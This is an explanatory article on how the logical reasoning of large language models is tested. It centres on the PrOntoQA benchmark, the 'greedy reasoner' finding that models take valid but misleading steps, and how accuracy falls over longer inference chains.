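# Limits of logical reasoning in large language models: long inference chains, negation, dense constraints and the "greedy reasoner" finding

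## How is logical reasoning tested in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Deductive reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the starting statements are true. Since about 2020, researchers have tested how well these models reason deductively by giving them short problems whose exact answers are known and whose difficulty can be adjusted. In the early tests, accuracy fell when the arguments were longer, when they included some kinds of negation, and when more conditions had to hold at once. Newer models score far higher on many of the same tests.

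### Premises, rules and proofs

In logic, an argument is a list of sentences, one of which is the conclusion and the rest premises. Milne Publishing's open textbook *Part I* calls an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. Tests of logical reasoning in language models concern validity. "All cats are fish; Fae is a cat; therefore Fae is a fish" is valid, so a model that rejects the conclusion because cats are not fish has made a logical error.

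Logical validity depends on the form of the sentences rather than their subject. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of "Tom is tall and thin", which entails "Tom is tall" whatever the two adjectives mean. Inferring "Tom is not overweight" from "Tom is thin" requires knowing what the words mean. Many older datasets of textual inference did not separate these two kinds of inference, because their labels were based on what typical annotators accept. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a model could do well on such a dataset by reproducing common human fallacies.

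An inference rule is a pattern that licenses a conclusion from premises. Two rules come up constantly:

- **Modus ponens**, ((p → q) ∧ p) ⊢ q: from "if p then q" and "p", conclude "q".
- **Modus tollens**, ((p → q) ∧ ¬q) ⊢ ¬p: from "if p then q" and "not q", conclude "not p".

The arrow stands for "if … then", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and ⊢ for "from this one can derive". If rain always comes with clouds, modus ponens lets us infer from rain that there are clouds, and modus tollens lets us infer from a cloudless sky that it isn't raining. A proof is a sequence of such steps. In the simplest kind, which Milne Publishing calls a direct proof, the writer numbers the premises, adds lines that follow from earlier ones by a rule, and stops at the conclusion.

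Propositional logic treats whole statements as units and joins them with connectives such as "and" and "not". First-order logic also represents the structure within statements, using names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). In first-order logic, modus ponens derives carnivore(fae) from ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)) and cat(fae).

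Neither logic can directly express "normally" or "usually". Default reasoning deals with those words, and *Towards Systematic Evaluation of Logical Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Parmar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the test set LogicBench. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. The reasonable conclusion is that A is an exception and B is on the table.

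### Constraints, and two meanings of "non-monotonic"

Some tests replace the chain of rules with a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the solver must give values to variables so that every condition holds. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each live in one of three houses in a row. Ann does not live next to Ben, and Ben lives somewhere to the left of Cal. Of the six possible arrangements, only Ben, Cal, Ann satisfies both conditions. A solver can start by assuming that Ann lives in the first house. Ben must then live in the third, which puts him to the right of Cal, so the solver withdraws the assumption and tries another, a method called backtracking.

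The literature uses "non-monotonic" in two senses. The standard one comes from logic. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, which means that if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it still follows when any further premises Σ′ are added. Default reasoning lacks this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of Tweety, a bird presumed to fly until one learns that it is a penguin. LogicBench uses the word in this sense, for conclusions that an exception can overturn.

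*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of house puzzles like the toy case but larger, also uses "non-monotonic reasoning" to describe backtracking from a failed assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises a related phenomenon, in which a reasoner retracts an inference after finding an inconsistency in information already at hand. But the puzzles are strictly monotonic, because their solution follows deductively from the clues and no extra clue could make it stop following. The solver withdraws only a trial assumption. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), which has models translate problems into logic programs, uses ZebraLogic but adds two other benchmarks specifically to cover non-monotonic reasoning. A poor score on "non-monotonic reasoning" may therefore reflect difficulty with exceptions or a separate difficulty with search.

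### Why the questions are about wumpuses

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) started this line of testing with the RuleTaker dataset, described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. A program generated small sets of facts and rules, worked out everything that followed from them, and put the result into template English such as "Big people are rough". Their trained model judged statements true or false with 99% accuracy. It still scored about 95% or better on some questions that needed longer chains of rules than any in its training data.

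A question's depth is the length of its inference chain, measured as the number of steps, or hops, needed to get from the premises to the answer. At depth 0, the text already states the answer. If Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, then "Bob is green" has depth 2. A generator can produce as many questions as needed at each depth while keeping the vocabulary and sentence patterns fixed, which is hardly possible with questions collected from exams or the web.

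Artificial problems let researchers control difficulty and separate reasoning from recall. A model asked whether a cat is an animal can answer from memory and ignore the premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that, similarly, a model that has learned the theorem about odd cycles can tell without any search that a certain graph needs more than two colours. The PrOntoQA dataset, from Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), therefore includes questions about invented categories such as "wumpus" and "tumpus", which a model cannot answer from memory, as well as questions about real categories such as cats and mammals.

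Invented words can lower a model's score, though. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey evidence that models do worse on abstract or unfamiliar subjects, which is known as the content effect. A low score on problems about wumpuses may thus understate how well the same model reasons about cats. Parmar and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-3.5, to turn their logical templates into short everyday stories. These read more naturally, but they also let models use ordinary knowledge to answer.

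Another problem is contamination, where a right answer may show only that the model saw the question and its answer in its training text. Freshly generated questions avoid exact repeats, but the model may still have trained on the same type of question, since the code for PrOntoQA is public and Saparov and He suggest using it to train models.

Artificial questions can also contain clues that give away the answer. In the first version of PrOntoQA, each queried property appeared in exactly one sentence of the context. If the question was whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, a model could find the one sentence ending in "is a vertebrate" or "is not a vertebrate" and copy its answer. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT got almost every label right on this version. Saparov and He then added a distractor sentence, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", which mentions the property but is irrelevant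 to Sally. The context now contains both phrases, so matching words is no longer enough to answer the question.

### Prompts, chains of thought and reasoning models

The way a question is presented matters nearly as much as its content. Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples before the new question, so that the model can pick up the task without further training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of including worked steps in those examples. One problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also spelled out the arithmetic, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

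When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning steps, or give its reasons after the answer, it did about as well as with no chain of thought. The benefit of chain of thought therefore does not come merely from producing more text. PrOntoQA also uses chain-of-thought prompts, each containing eight solved questions with full proofs, followed by the question to solve.

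An ordinary chat model, also called a "general" or "instruct" model in papers, is trained to follow instructions and may answer fairly directly. A reasoning model is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model tries many responses during this training, and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 as a model of this kind. On the 2024 exams of a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the chat model GPT-4o.

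The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its training method in more detail. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards that a program can compute, based on whether the answer matched, the code ran properly and the output had the right format. A reward for matching the answer does not depend on the steps that led to it. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an opening stage of training on thousands of conversational examples, followed by alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and training on selected responses.

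Scores from before and after September 2024 therefore often describe two quite different kinds of system, even where the test is the same.

### Right answers and right proofs

A question in the style of PrOntoQA might read: "Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a jompus. Every jompus is cold. Every rompus is not cold. Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is cold." The proof applies modus ponens three times to show that Max is a tumpus, therefore a jompus, and therefore cold.

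Suppose a model writes: "Every wumpus is a rompus, so Max is a rompus. Every rompus is cold, so Max is cold. True." Its first premise is made up and its second contradicts the text, yet "true" is the correct label. The response therefore counts toward label accuracy, the share of final answers that are right regardless of the reasoning, but not toward proof accuracy, the share of written proofs whose steps are valid and reach the goal.

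Guessing inflates label accuracy further. Random guessing scores, on average, 50% on a balanced true/false test and 25% on questions with four options. If a model solves a share s of the true/false questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so a score of 60% corresponds to solving only 20%. Guessing almost never solves a puzzle with a whole grid to fill in, so a low score there is not comparable with a low score on true/false questions. Sample size also limits precision. Saparov and He ran 400 questions per condition, so scores near 50% have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

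A score well below chance can reveal a systematic error. When Clark and colleagues trained a model only on depth-0 questions, it scored 11% at depth 5, much worse than random guessing. The model had probably learned to treat anything the text did not state outright as false, which gives the wrong answer for facts that need a proof.

Responses like the one about Max occur in practice. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, collected 10,830 responses from ten models, used GPT-4o to translate each step into first-order logic, and passed the result to an automated theorem prover. Asked whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 instead proved that Anne is big, but still gave the right label. In another response, a small reasoning model built a tidy proof on the unsupported claim that Sally is a gorpus. The reverse also happened when GPT-4o used correct steps to derive that Bob is white,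 then gave the wrong final answer.

On four-hop questions from a successor to PrOntoQA, the two kinds of model had similar label accuracy, but the reasoning models wrote valid proofs much more consistently. DeepSeek-R1 produced fully correct chains in over 96% of cases. However, the method depends on simple language. It failed on about 1% of responses to each of the two template-based datasets, but on 32% of responses to FOLIO, a dataset written by people. This is another practical reason why most logic tests use stilted English.

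Label accuracy is much more misleading on some tasks than on others. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers to school arithmetic problems by hand and found that only two rested on faulty reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model Grok 3 mini reached the right final answer on 71.5% of problems, but on only 6.0% when every step also had to be sound.

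Proof accuracy also depends on how strictly the proof is marked. The strictest of the four versions that Saparov and He define accepts only single applications of the permitted rule, so it penalises a model for skipping an obvious line, as people often do. Their more lenient versions agreed better with label accuracy, and they concluded that labels are a reasonable measure of reasoning on their test. Some of that agreement seems to result from the marking method itself. Their published procedure accepts a sentence if any chain of rules leads to it from the context, so under lenient marking "Max is cold" could pass as a single step that skips several lines, even after the nonsense about rompuses.

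OpenAI withholds o1's raw chain of thought and shows users only a summary, so an outside tester can mark only the proof that appears in the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou address this by asking for the proof itself, in a small formal language that a program can check line by line. Their checker ignores minor notation errors and reports the first substantive error, which helps to distinguish a bad plan from a good one with mistakes in carrying it out.

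## What did the "greedy reasoner" study find?

In September 2022, Saparov and He of New York University tested how often OpenAI's GPT-3 models failed to prove a statement because they took an invalid step, and how often because they took valid steps that led away from the goal. When the best of those models failed, its first mistake was usually a valid step in the wrong direction. The phrase "greedy reasoners" comes from the title of their paper, which was released in October 2022 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

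### How PrOntoQA generates a question

PrOntoQA stands for "Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering". An ontology here is a small hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. A concept can also have a property, such as being warm-blooded.

A program first generates an ontology of 3 to 10 concepts in a hierarchy without branches. It then assigns a named individual to a randomly chosen concept and builds a proof by moving up the hierarchy. Each hop is one application of modus ponens, and the program stops when the proof has the number of hops the experimenter chose. The last hop may conclude that the individual belongs to a concept or that it has that concept's property.

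Next, the program uses a small grammar to write the context, turning each link and property into a sentence such as "Every cat is a carnivore". It then derives the query and a reference chain of thought from the proof. The query is either the proof's conclusion or its negation, chosen at random, so "true" and "false" are equally likely to be correct.

The program also inserts the distractor sentence at a random position, so that a model can't answer by matching words. The distractor gives the opposite of the property in question to a concept off the ladder. It therefore always points to the wrong answer, which matters when a model departs from the correct chain of reasoning.

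The grammar is simple enough that a program can also translate each sentence of a model's answer back into a logical formula and check whether the formula follows from the context and the earlier sentences. This let Saparov and He mark thousands of proofs line by line without human graders.

### Where the proof about Fae can go wrong

One of the published questions concerns a cat named Fae. It gives a chain of categories from cat through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal, and states that carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded and animals are multicellular. The model must decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true.

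The proof takes two hops. Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.

After the first hop, however, the model can also apply the rule that carnivores are mammals and conclude that Fae is a mammal. This follows from the text by modus ponens but doesn't help, because nothing in the context about mammals, vertebrates or animals bears on whether Fae is herbivorous. A model that takes this step can go on to infer, validly, that Fae is a vertebrate, an animal and multicellular without getting any closer to the goal. Saparov and He call "Fae is a mammal" a misleading step. Proof planning is the ability to avoid such steps by choosing, from several valid next steps, one that leads to the goal.

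The ladder has no branches, so a model has at most two options at any rung. It can keep climbing or, if the rung has a property, state that property. Working backwards from the goal would leave it almost no choices, because only carnivores are "not herbivorous", only cats are carnivores, and Fae is a cat. A distractor could cause one false start, which would end at once because nothing links the distractor's concept to Fae. PrOntoQA therefore requires very little planning, so a failure on it is serious, but a model that succeeds may still be unable to plan a hard proof.

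### Three tests of a step

Every sentence in the model's chain of thought counts as a step, even one that only repeats a rule from the context. The marking program applies three tests to each step.

The first is validity. A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only rule in the worked examples. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger system of logic. In practice the models used just one extra rule:

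∀x(f(x) → g(x)), ∀x(g(x) → h(x)) ⊢ ∀x(f(x) → h(x))

With it, one can combine "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals", without mentioning Fae. A conclusion that follows in neither way is invalid.

An atomic step applies a rule exactly once. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but not atomic, because it skips the line about carnivores.

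The last test, utility, compares the step with the reference proof, or gold proof. A step is misleading if its premises are in the gold proof but its conclusion is not. Any other step is "correct", which here means only that it is not where the model leaves the gold proof. If the model continues from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate", the new step is just as useless, but it does not count as misleading because the model had already left the gold proof.

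Combining the tests gives seven types of step:

| Already written | Next sentence | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat; cats are carnivores | Fae is a carnivore | Strictly valid, atomic, correct ("canonical") |
| Fae is a carnivore; carnivores are mammals | Fae is a mammal | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading |
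| Fae is a cat | Every cat is not herbivorous | Broadly valid, correct |
| Fae is a cat | Every cat is a mammal | Broadly valid, misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

A proof passes if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if the model also wrote other steps. The four measures of proof accuracy differ in which steps they accept. Strict proof accuracy accepts only canonical steps. "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts strictly valid steps that leave out lines, and broad proof accuracy also accepts broadly valid steps. Valid proof accuracy, which Saparov and He used for their main results, accepts all three kinds. Under this measure, a proof with a misleading step still passes if the model eventually reaches the conclusion through valid steps.

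Later researchers kept the distinction between validity and usefulness. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes repeated findings that neither property guarantees the other. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Zhou, Ye and colleagues adapted the three tests to other datasets, but found utility impractical to measure without a gold proof. They replaced it with relevance, meaning whether a later step uses the conclusion. Relevance is worse at catching wrong turns. For example, "Fae is a mammal" counts as relevant if the model then concludes from it that Fae is a vertebrate, even when neither step helps the proof.

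### The 48 experiments

Saparov and He tested six versions of GPT-3. The smallest had about 350 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The most capable, text-davinci-002, had further training on human feedback. The paper calls it InstructGPT.

The researchers varied the questions in three ways. The proofs had 1, 3 or 5 hops. The context sentences came either bottom-up, in the order they are used in the proof, or top-down, in the reverse order. The ontology was fictional, false or true. Fictional ontologies used invented concepts such as wumpuses. False ones arranged real words at random, producing statements such as "All mammals are cats". The researchers wrote the three true ontologies by hand.

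That makes 18 combinations, and runs on the smaller models brought the total to 48 experiments of 400 questions each. The program generated the eight solved examples in each prompt with the same settings as the test question. The models used greedy decoding, meaning they always output the most probable next token.

### Where accuracy fell

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. The paper could not explain why this model did so much better than its predecessor, text-davinci-001. One possible factor was that the newer model could handle about twice as much text. The remaining results, apart from some comparisons by model size, therefore describe only text-davinci-002.

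That model handled one and three hops well. With five hops, a fictional ontology and top-down order, its valid proof accuracy was 54.5%, which Saparov and He describe as chance. Under such lenient marking, a model that wrote only a guessed conclusion would pass about half the time.

Sentence order made little difference on short proofs but a clear difference on long ones. The paper suggests that bottom-up order is easier because the model can go through the context in the same direction as the proof. The two orders also seem to differ in where they place a concept's property. In the published bottom-up examples, the property comes before the concept's link to the next concept, while in the top-down examples it comes after. At the last fork, top-down order therefore puts the wrong option before the right one. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

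The model did much better with true ontologies, where its accuracy did not fall between three and five hops. False ontologies were slightly harder than fictional ones. Saparov and He conclude that the model used background knowledge about animals to skip hops, and that this reliance could be a problem in unfamiliar settings.

Part of the gain could have come from worked examples that used the same hierarchy as the test question. If the program drew evenly from only three true ontologies, the chance that none of the eight examples used the same one as the test question was (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so nearly every prompt would have included a proof about the same hierarchy. The fictional questions would not have had this advantage, because their hierarchies were random.

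### Why the first error matters

Even on the five-hop fictional questions, the large majority of individual steps followed from what came before. The paper classifies 93.2% as strictly valid, 2.4% as broadly valid and 5.9% as invalid. These shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one is slightly off.

Occasional invalid steps might seem enough to explain the failures, without bringing in planning. A five-hop gold proof has eleven sentences. If each had an independent 5.9% chance of being invalid, about half of all proofs would contain at least one invalid sentence.

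Saparov and He identified the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. For text-davinci-002, this was far more often a strictly valid, atomic, misleading step than an invalid one. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first with an invalid step or a skipped line. As the models got larger, those errors became rarer and misleading steps became the usual first error.

A published failure shows how the two kinds of error can be connected. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The gold proof goes from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, then uses the rule that dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT made the first four hops correctly, but at dumpus it missed the rule about heat and continued to vumpus and then numpus. No sentence in the context leads beyond numpus, so the model made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses. Jompus comes before zumpus in the chain,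 and the model followed the rules from there back to zumpus, where it had started. It finally concluded that Alex is feisty, which was not the question, and answered "true" when the right answer was "false".

This proof contained one misleading step, and the invalid step came only after the model had run out of rules. In a talk about the study, *A systematic analysis of chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, He (2022) gives a shorter example that begins the same way. Here Alex is a jompus, the question is whether Alex is fruity, and the relevant rule is that numpuses are not fruity. The model reached numpus but continued past it to dumpus, again the top of the hierarchy. It then claimed that dumpuses are impuses, and because impuses are fruity, it concluded that Alex is fruity. The invented rule connected Alex to the distractor, the only other sentence about fruitiness, which was included because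 it gives the wrong answer.

Many correct proofs also contain misleading steps, so the model sometimes recovered by going back to the rule it had passed over. Saparov and He counted the steps this took and found that the longer the model had strayed from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return.

This is good evidence that wrong turns usually came first, but it does not fully establish that they caused the failures. A direct test, which the study did not include, would remove the sentence that offers the wrong turn, leave the rest of the question unchanged, and measure how much accuracy improves. The two worked cases make a causal link plausible, since the made-up rule appears exactly where the valid ones run out.

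### What "greedy" means here

In computer science, a greedy algorithm takes whichever option looks best at the moment, without looking ahead or reconsidering. Saparov and He use the phrase "greedy reasoners" only in their paper's title and do not define it. It refers to their finding that the model makes valid steps but does not systematically explore the alternatives when several are available. They compare this to a walk on a graph whose edges are valid steps. The model nearly always moves along an edge, but at a fork it sometimes takes the wrong one.

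The analogy with a greedy algorithm is loose. A greedy algorithm ranks its options by some score, but the study did not identify any basis on which the model chose one branch over another. A reasoner that picked a branch at random and rarely turned back would show the same pattern.

Greedy reasoning is also different from greedy decoding, although the main experiments used greedy decoding and one might suspect that it caused the problem. The final version of the paper, from March 2023, includes an experiment from late October 2022 that addresses this. It uses self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of thought and combines them. For each of 100 questions in the hardest setting, Saparov and He sampled 40 chains with some randomness. They gave each chain of n tokens the score

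exp( (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenⱼ | earlier tokens) )

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. They then added up the scores of all chains that expressed the same proof and chose the proof with the highest total. Valid proof accuracy was 56%, compared with 54.5% under greedy decoding.

When the model was asked whether Polly is angry, one sampled chain was the correct proof and scored 0.954. Another went three steps too far, made up the rule that rompuses are not angry, and scored 0.978, so the model was more confident in the wrong proof. From cases like this, Saparov and He infer that it would not help to search for the most probable proof overall, for example with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and extends the most probable ones. The example supports this inference less strongly than it appears to, because the score is averaged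 per token and so does not penalize a proof for extra steps.

A second added experiment, from November 2022, tried to teach the model to explore. The worked examples in the prompt now showed depth-first search, including wrong turns and recoveries. This kind of search follows a path until it fails, then returns to the last fork to try another. The model's accuracy was 55%.

Neither change made a significant difference, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful one. With 100 questions in the new condition and, apparently, the original 400 in the old, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. According to the paper's abstract, models "are not able to systematically explore the different options". The main experiments show that the model did not do so, but the evidence that it could not comes largely from the depth-first test, which used one style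 of prompt and 100 questions.

Each PrOntoQA question has a single proof, so the model never has to choose between a short proof and a long one. The study therefore did not measure a preference for the shortest proof, though some later work has interpreted the finding that way. The model's failed attempts could be much longer than the gold proof. On the question of whether Alex is hot, its failed attempt runs to 21 sentences, where 11 would have been enough.

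### How far the finding reaches

Saparov and He acknowledge that their test is narrow. It uses one deduction rule, simple sentences and at most five hops, and all the models belong to the GPT-3 family. A follow-up dataset added other rules and wider proofs. The unbranched ontologies also limit the test, since they give every fork only two options.

Using only modus ponens and simple sentences makes the planning failure easier to believe, because the model had few other difficulties. The finding is harder to generalise, though, because the study tested only one model family. The paper refers to "LLMs" throughout, but the pattern it describes, valid steps with poor planning, comes from text-davinci-002. The smaller models failed in other ways, and the study included no larger model to show whether planning would improve with scale, as the validity of steps had.

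The paper argues that the problem would be worse in mathematics, where a proof may offer many more possible next steps, and that chain-of-thought prompting would not be enough there. It recommends better search strategies, possibly with part of the reasoning in symbolic form. That argument was about prompting models such as InstructGPT, and was made two years before reasoning models appeared.

### PrOntoQA on newer models

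Two groups reran the benchmark in papers from 2025, and the stronger models no longer failed at five hops. Zhou and colleagues used 500 five-hop questions. When simply asked to answer from the facts, the chat model GPT-4o got 98.8% right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got all of them right. Among smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.6%. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered Llama's score to 48.9%. But after training on worked solutions, including PrOntoQA problems with only three hops, it scored 99.6% on the five-hop questions, so its earlier low scores on this test were not due to a fixed limit of its size.

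Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, compared answers with and without a chain of thought:

| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 | 77.4% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.9% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 99.6% |

The "direct" scores in the two papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues wanted an answer without intermediate reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used a direct prompt that did not forbid such reasoning, and they note that logic questions tend to draw out step-by-step reasoning anyway. This may be why GPT-4o looks so much better than GPT-4 when both answer "directly".

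All these figures are label accuracies, so they do not measure how often the newer models take a misleading step. However, scores of 97% to 100% would be very unlikely if misleading steps still led to dead ends and made-up rules as they did in 2022. Zheng and colleagues' step-by-step checks of DeepSeek-R1 also suggest that misleading steps now do less damage.

There is some evidence that models kept taking unnecessary steps even when these no longer led them to wrong answers. Li and colleagues took correct answers that GPT-4 had produced with SymbCoT, a method that translates the problem into symbols and plans a solution before carrying it out, and removed everything the proof did not need. On PrOntoQA, about 74% of the reasoning was left. The other quarter was not necessarily all misleading steps, since it could include irrelevant premises and repetition. Still, the result suggests that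 GPT-4 did not take the most direct route to the conclusion, and that it could reach the correct answer anyway when the hierarchy had ten concepts or fewer.

By 2026, saturation was a problem for many reasoning tests besides PrOntoQA. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark, reports that three leading models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing natural-language reasoning benchmarks. Its own questions were hard enough to separate seven models, which scored between 44.6% and 77.6%. A test of proof planning in such models would also need to be harder than PrOntoQA, with more options at each step and longer wrong paths before the mistake becomes obvious.

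## Does accuracy fall as inference chains get longer?

In the hardest setting of Saparov and He's study, text-davinci-002 performed no better than chance at five hops. Some decline with length is expected simply because a longer proof offers more chances to make a mistake. Later researchers have tried to measure how fast accuracy falls and to determine whether chain length is the cause.

### How small errors add up

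If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it gets all ten steps of a ten-step chain right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99%, it gets all the steps of a hundred-step chain right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest chain that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

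H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 69 steps correctly, and raising step accuracy to 99.9% extends that chain to about 693 steps. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs an error. In practice, models sometimes recover, as text-davinci-002 did when it went back to a rule it had skipped. Guessing also sets a minimum score, so on a balanced true/false test, accuracy on the ten-step chain above would be 80% rather than 60%. Steps vary in difficulty too, so a single hard inference can reduce accuracy more than ten easy ones.

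Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, checked how well pⁿ fits real scores. They gave five older models, not specialised for reasoning, tasks of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 problems at each length. One task was to track seven variables as their values changed. The best fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was p = 0.987, which predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%.

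The formula fit less well on a task about moving items around a small grid. For the same model, it predicts 48% accuracy at ten steps and 2.5% at fifty, but the actual scores were 25% and 10%. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce a curve like this, which drops early and then flattens.

In the third task, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and each new tie can change the relations among many of the other agents. The best model scored 35% at five steps and 5% at ten. Each step involves many inferences, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

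### Multi-LogiEval

*Multi-LogiEval* (Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) extended depth testing from modus ponens to 33 inference rules and patterns, using 1,552 yes/no questions. A depth-1 question needs one rule. At depths 2 to 5, the conclusion of each step becomes a premise of the next. The language model Claude 2 turned these chains into short stories, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

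One depth-2 story is about a photographer called Olivia. If she shot in the golden hours, her photos would win awards. She either shot in the golden hours or concentrated on rare wildlife. Her photos won no awards, so by modus tollens she did not shoot in the golden hours. She must therefore have concentrated on rare wildlife.

Six models answered the questions in a zero-shot setting, which means that the prompt told them to reason step by step but contained no solved examples. Their average accuracy fell from about 68% at depth 1 to about 43% at depth 5. That average combines three kinds of logic with very different results:

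| Average accuracy (%) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | 85.4 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 55.8 | 43.0 |
| First-order | 83.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 33.0 |
| Non-monotonic (default reasoning) | 35.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mean of the three | 68.1 | 53.9 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 43.9 |

The size of the drop also varied widely between models. On propositional questions, GPT-4 fell from 89% at depth 1 to 67% at depth 5, Gemini from 90% to 60%, and ChatGPT from 92% to 44%. The open model Yi-34B fell from 85% to 27%, and on first-order questions from 90% to 13%. Mistral-7B, the smallest open model, scored higher at depth 5 than the larger Yi-34B and Orca-2-13B on both propositional and first-order questions.

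Accuracy sometimes rose with depth, although under the pⁿ formula extra steps can never raise it. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Gemini all did better on propositional questions at depth 3 than at depth 2, with GPT-4 rising from 70% to 82%. Patel and colleagues suggest that the longer stories made it easier to match the facts to the premises. On the non-monotonic questions, average accuracy rose by 20 points between depths 1 and 5. The deeper questions add classical rules to a single default-reasoning step, and the researchers think the extra premises supply helpful context. Those questions also use fewer default patterns, with only one combination of rules at depth 5, and these may have been easier.

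For propositional logic alone, an accuracy of 85.4% per step predicts 45% over five steps (0.854⁵), close to the observed 43%. For first-order logic, the same formula predicts 40%, against an observed 33%. Using 68% as the accuracy per step predicts only 15% (0.68⁵), far below the observed 43%, but the 68% includes the poor non-monotonic scores.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because guessing on a yes/no test should keep the score from falling so low. Of the 1,552 answers, 1,126 are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 73%. Guessing "yes" and "no" in the same proportions as the answers would score 60%. Patel and colleagues calculate this second baseline for each depth. At depth 5 it is 83%, which implies that about nine in ten of those questions have the same answer. If the models had guessed at random when their chains broke, the average would not have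 fallen to 44%, so they must have leaned towards the rarer answer.

Depth 5 also has only 110 questions, drawn from a handful of rule combinations, so one hard combination could explain much of the final drop. The stories probably caused some errors too. In a separate trial, GPT-4 only translated first-order questions into formulas, and the theorem prover Prover9 did the inference. Accuracy was 56% at depth 1 and 60% at depth 5. A five-step chain is easy for a prover, so most of these errors presumably arose in the translation. Multi-LogiEval is good evidence that models of that generation struggled with stories that combined several rules, but weak evidence of how much each additional step lowers accuracy.

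### Proofs harder than the examples

The prompts in Multi-LogiEval's main test contained no solved examples. In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (2023), Saparov, Pang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 could write proofs more complex than the simple examples in their prompts. They extended PrOntoQA from one deduction rule to six and graded the models' written proofs rather than their answer labels.

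To test the effect of proof depth, the researchers showed the models example proofs of depth 2 and then asked for proofs of up to depth 5. Accuracy fell as the proofs got deeper, even when the examples were as deep as the test question, so the deeper proofs were harder in themselves.

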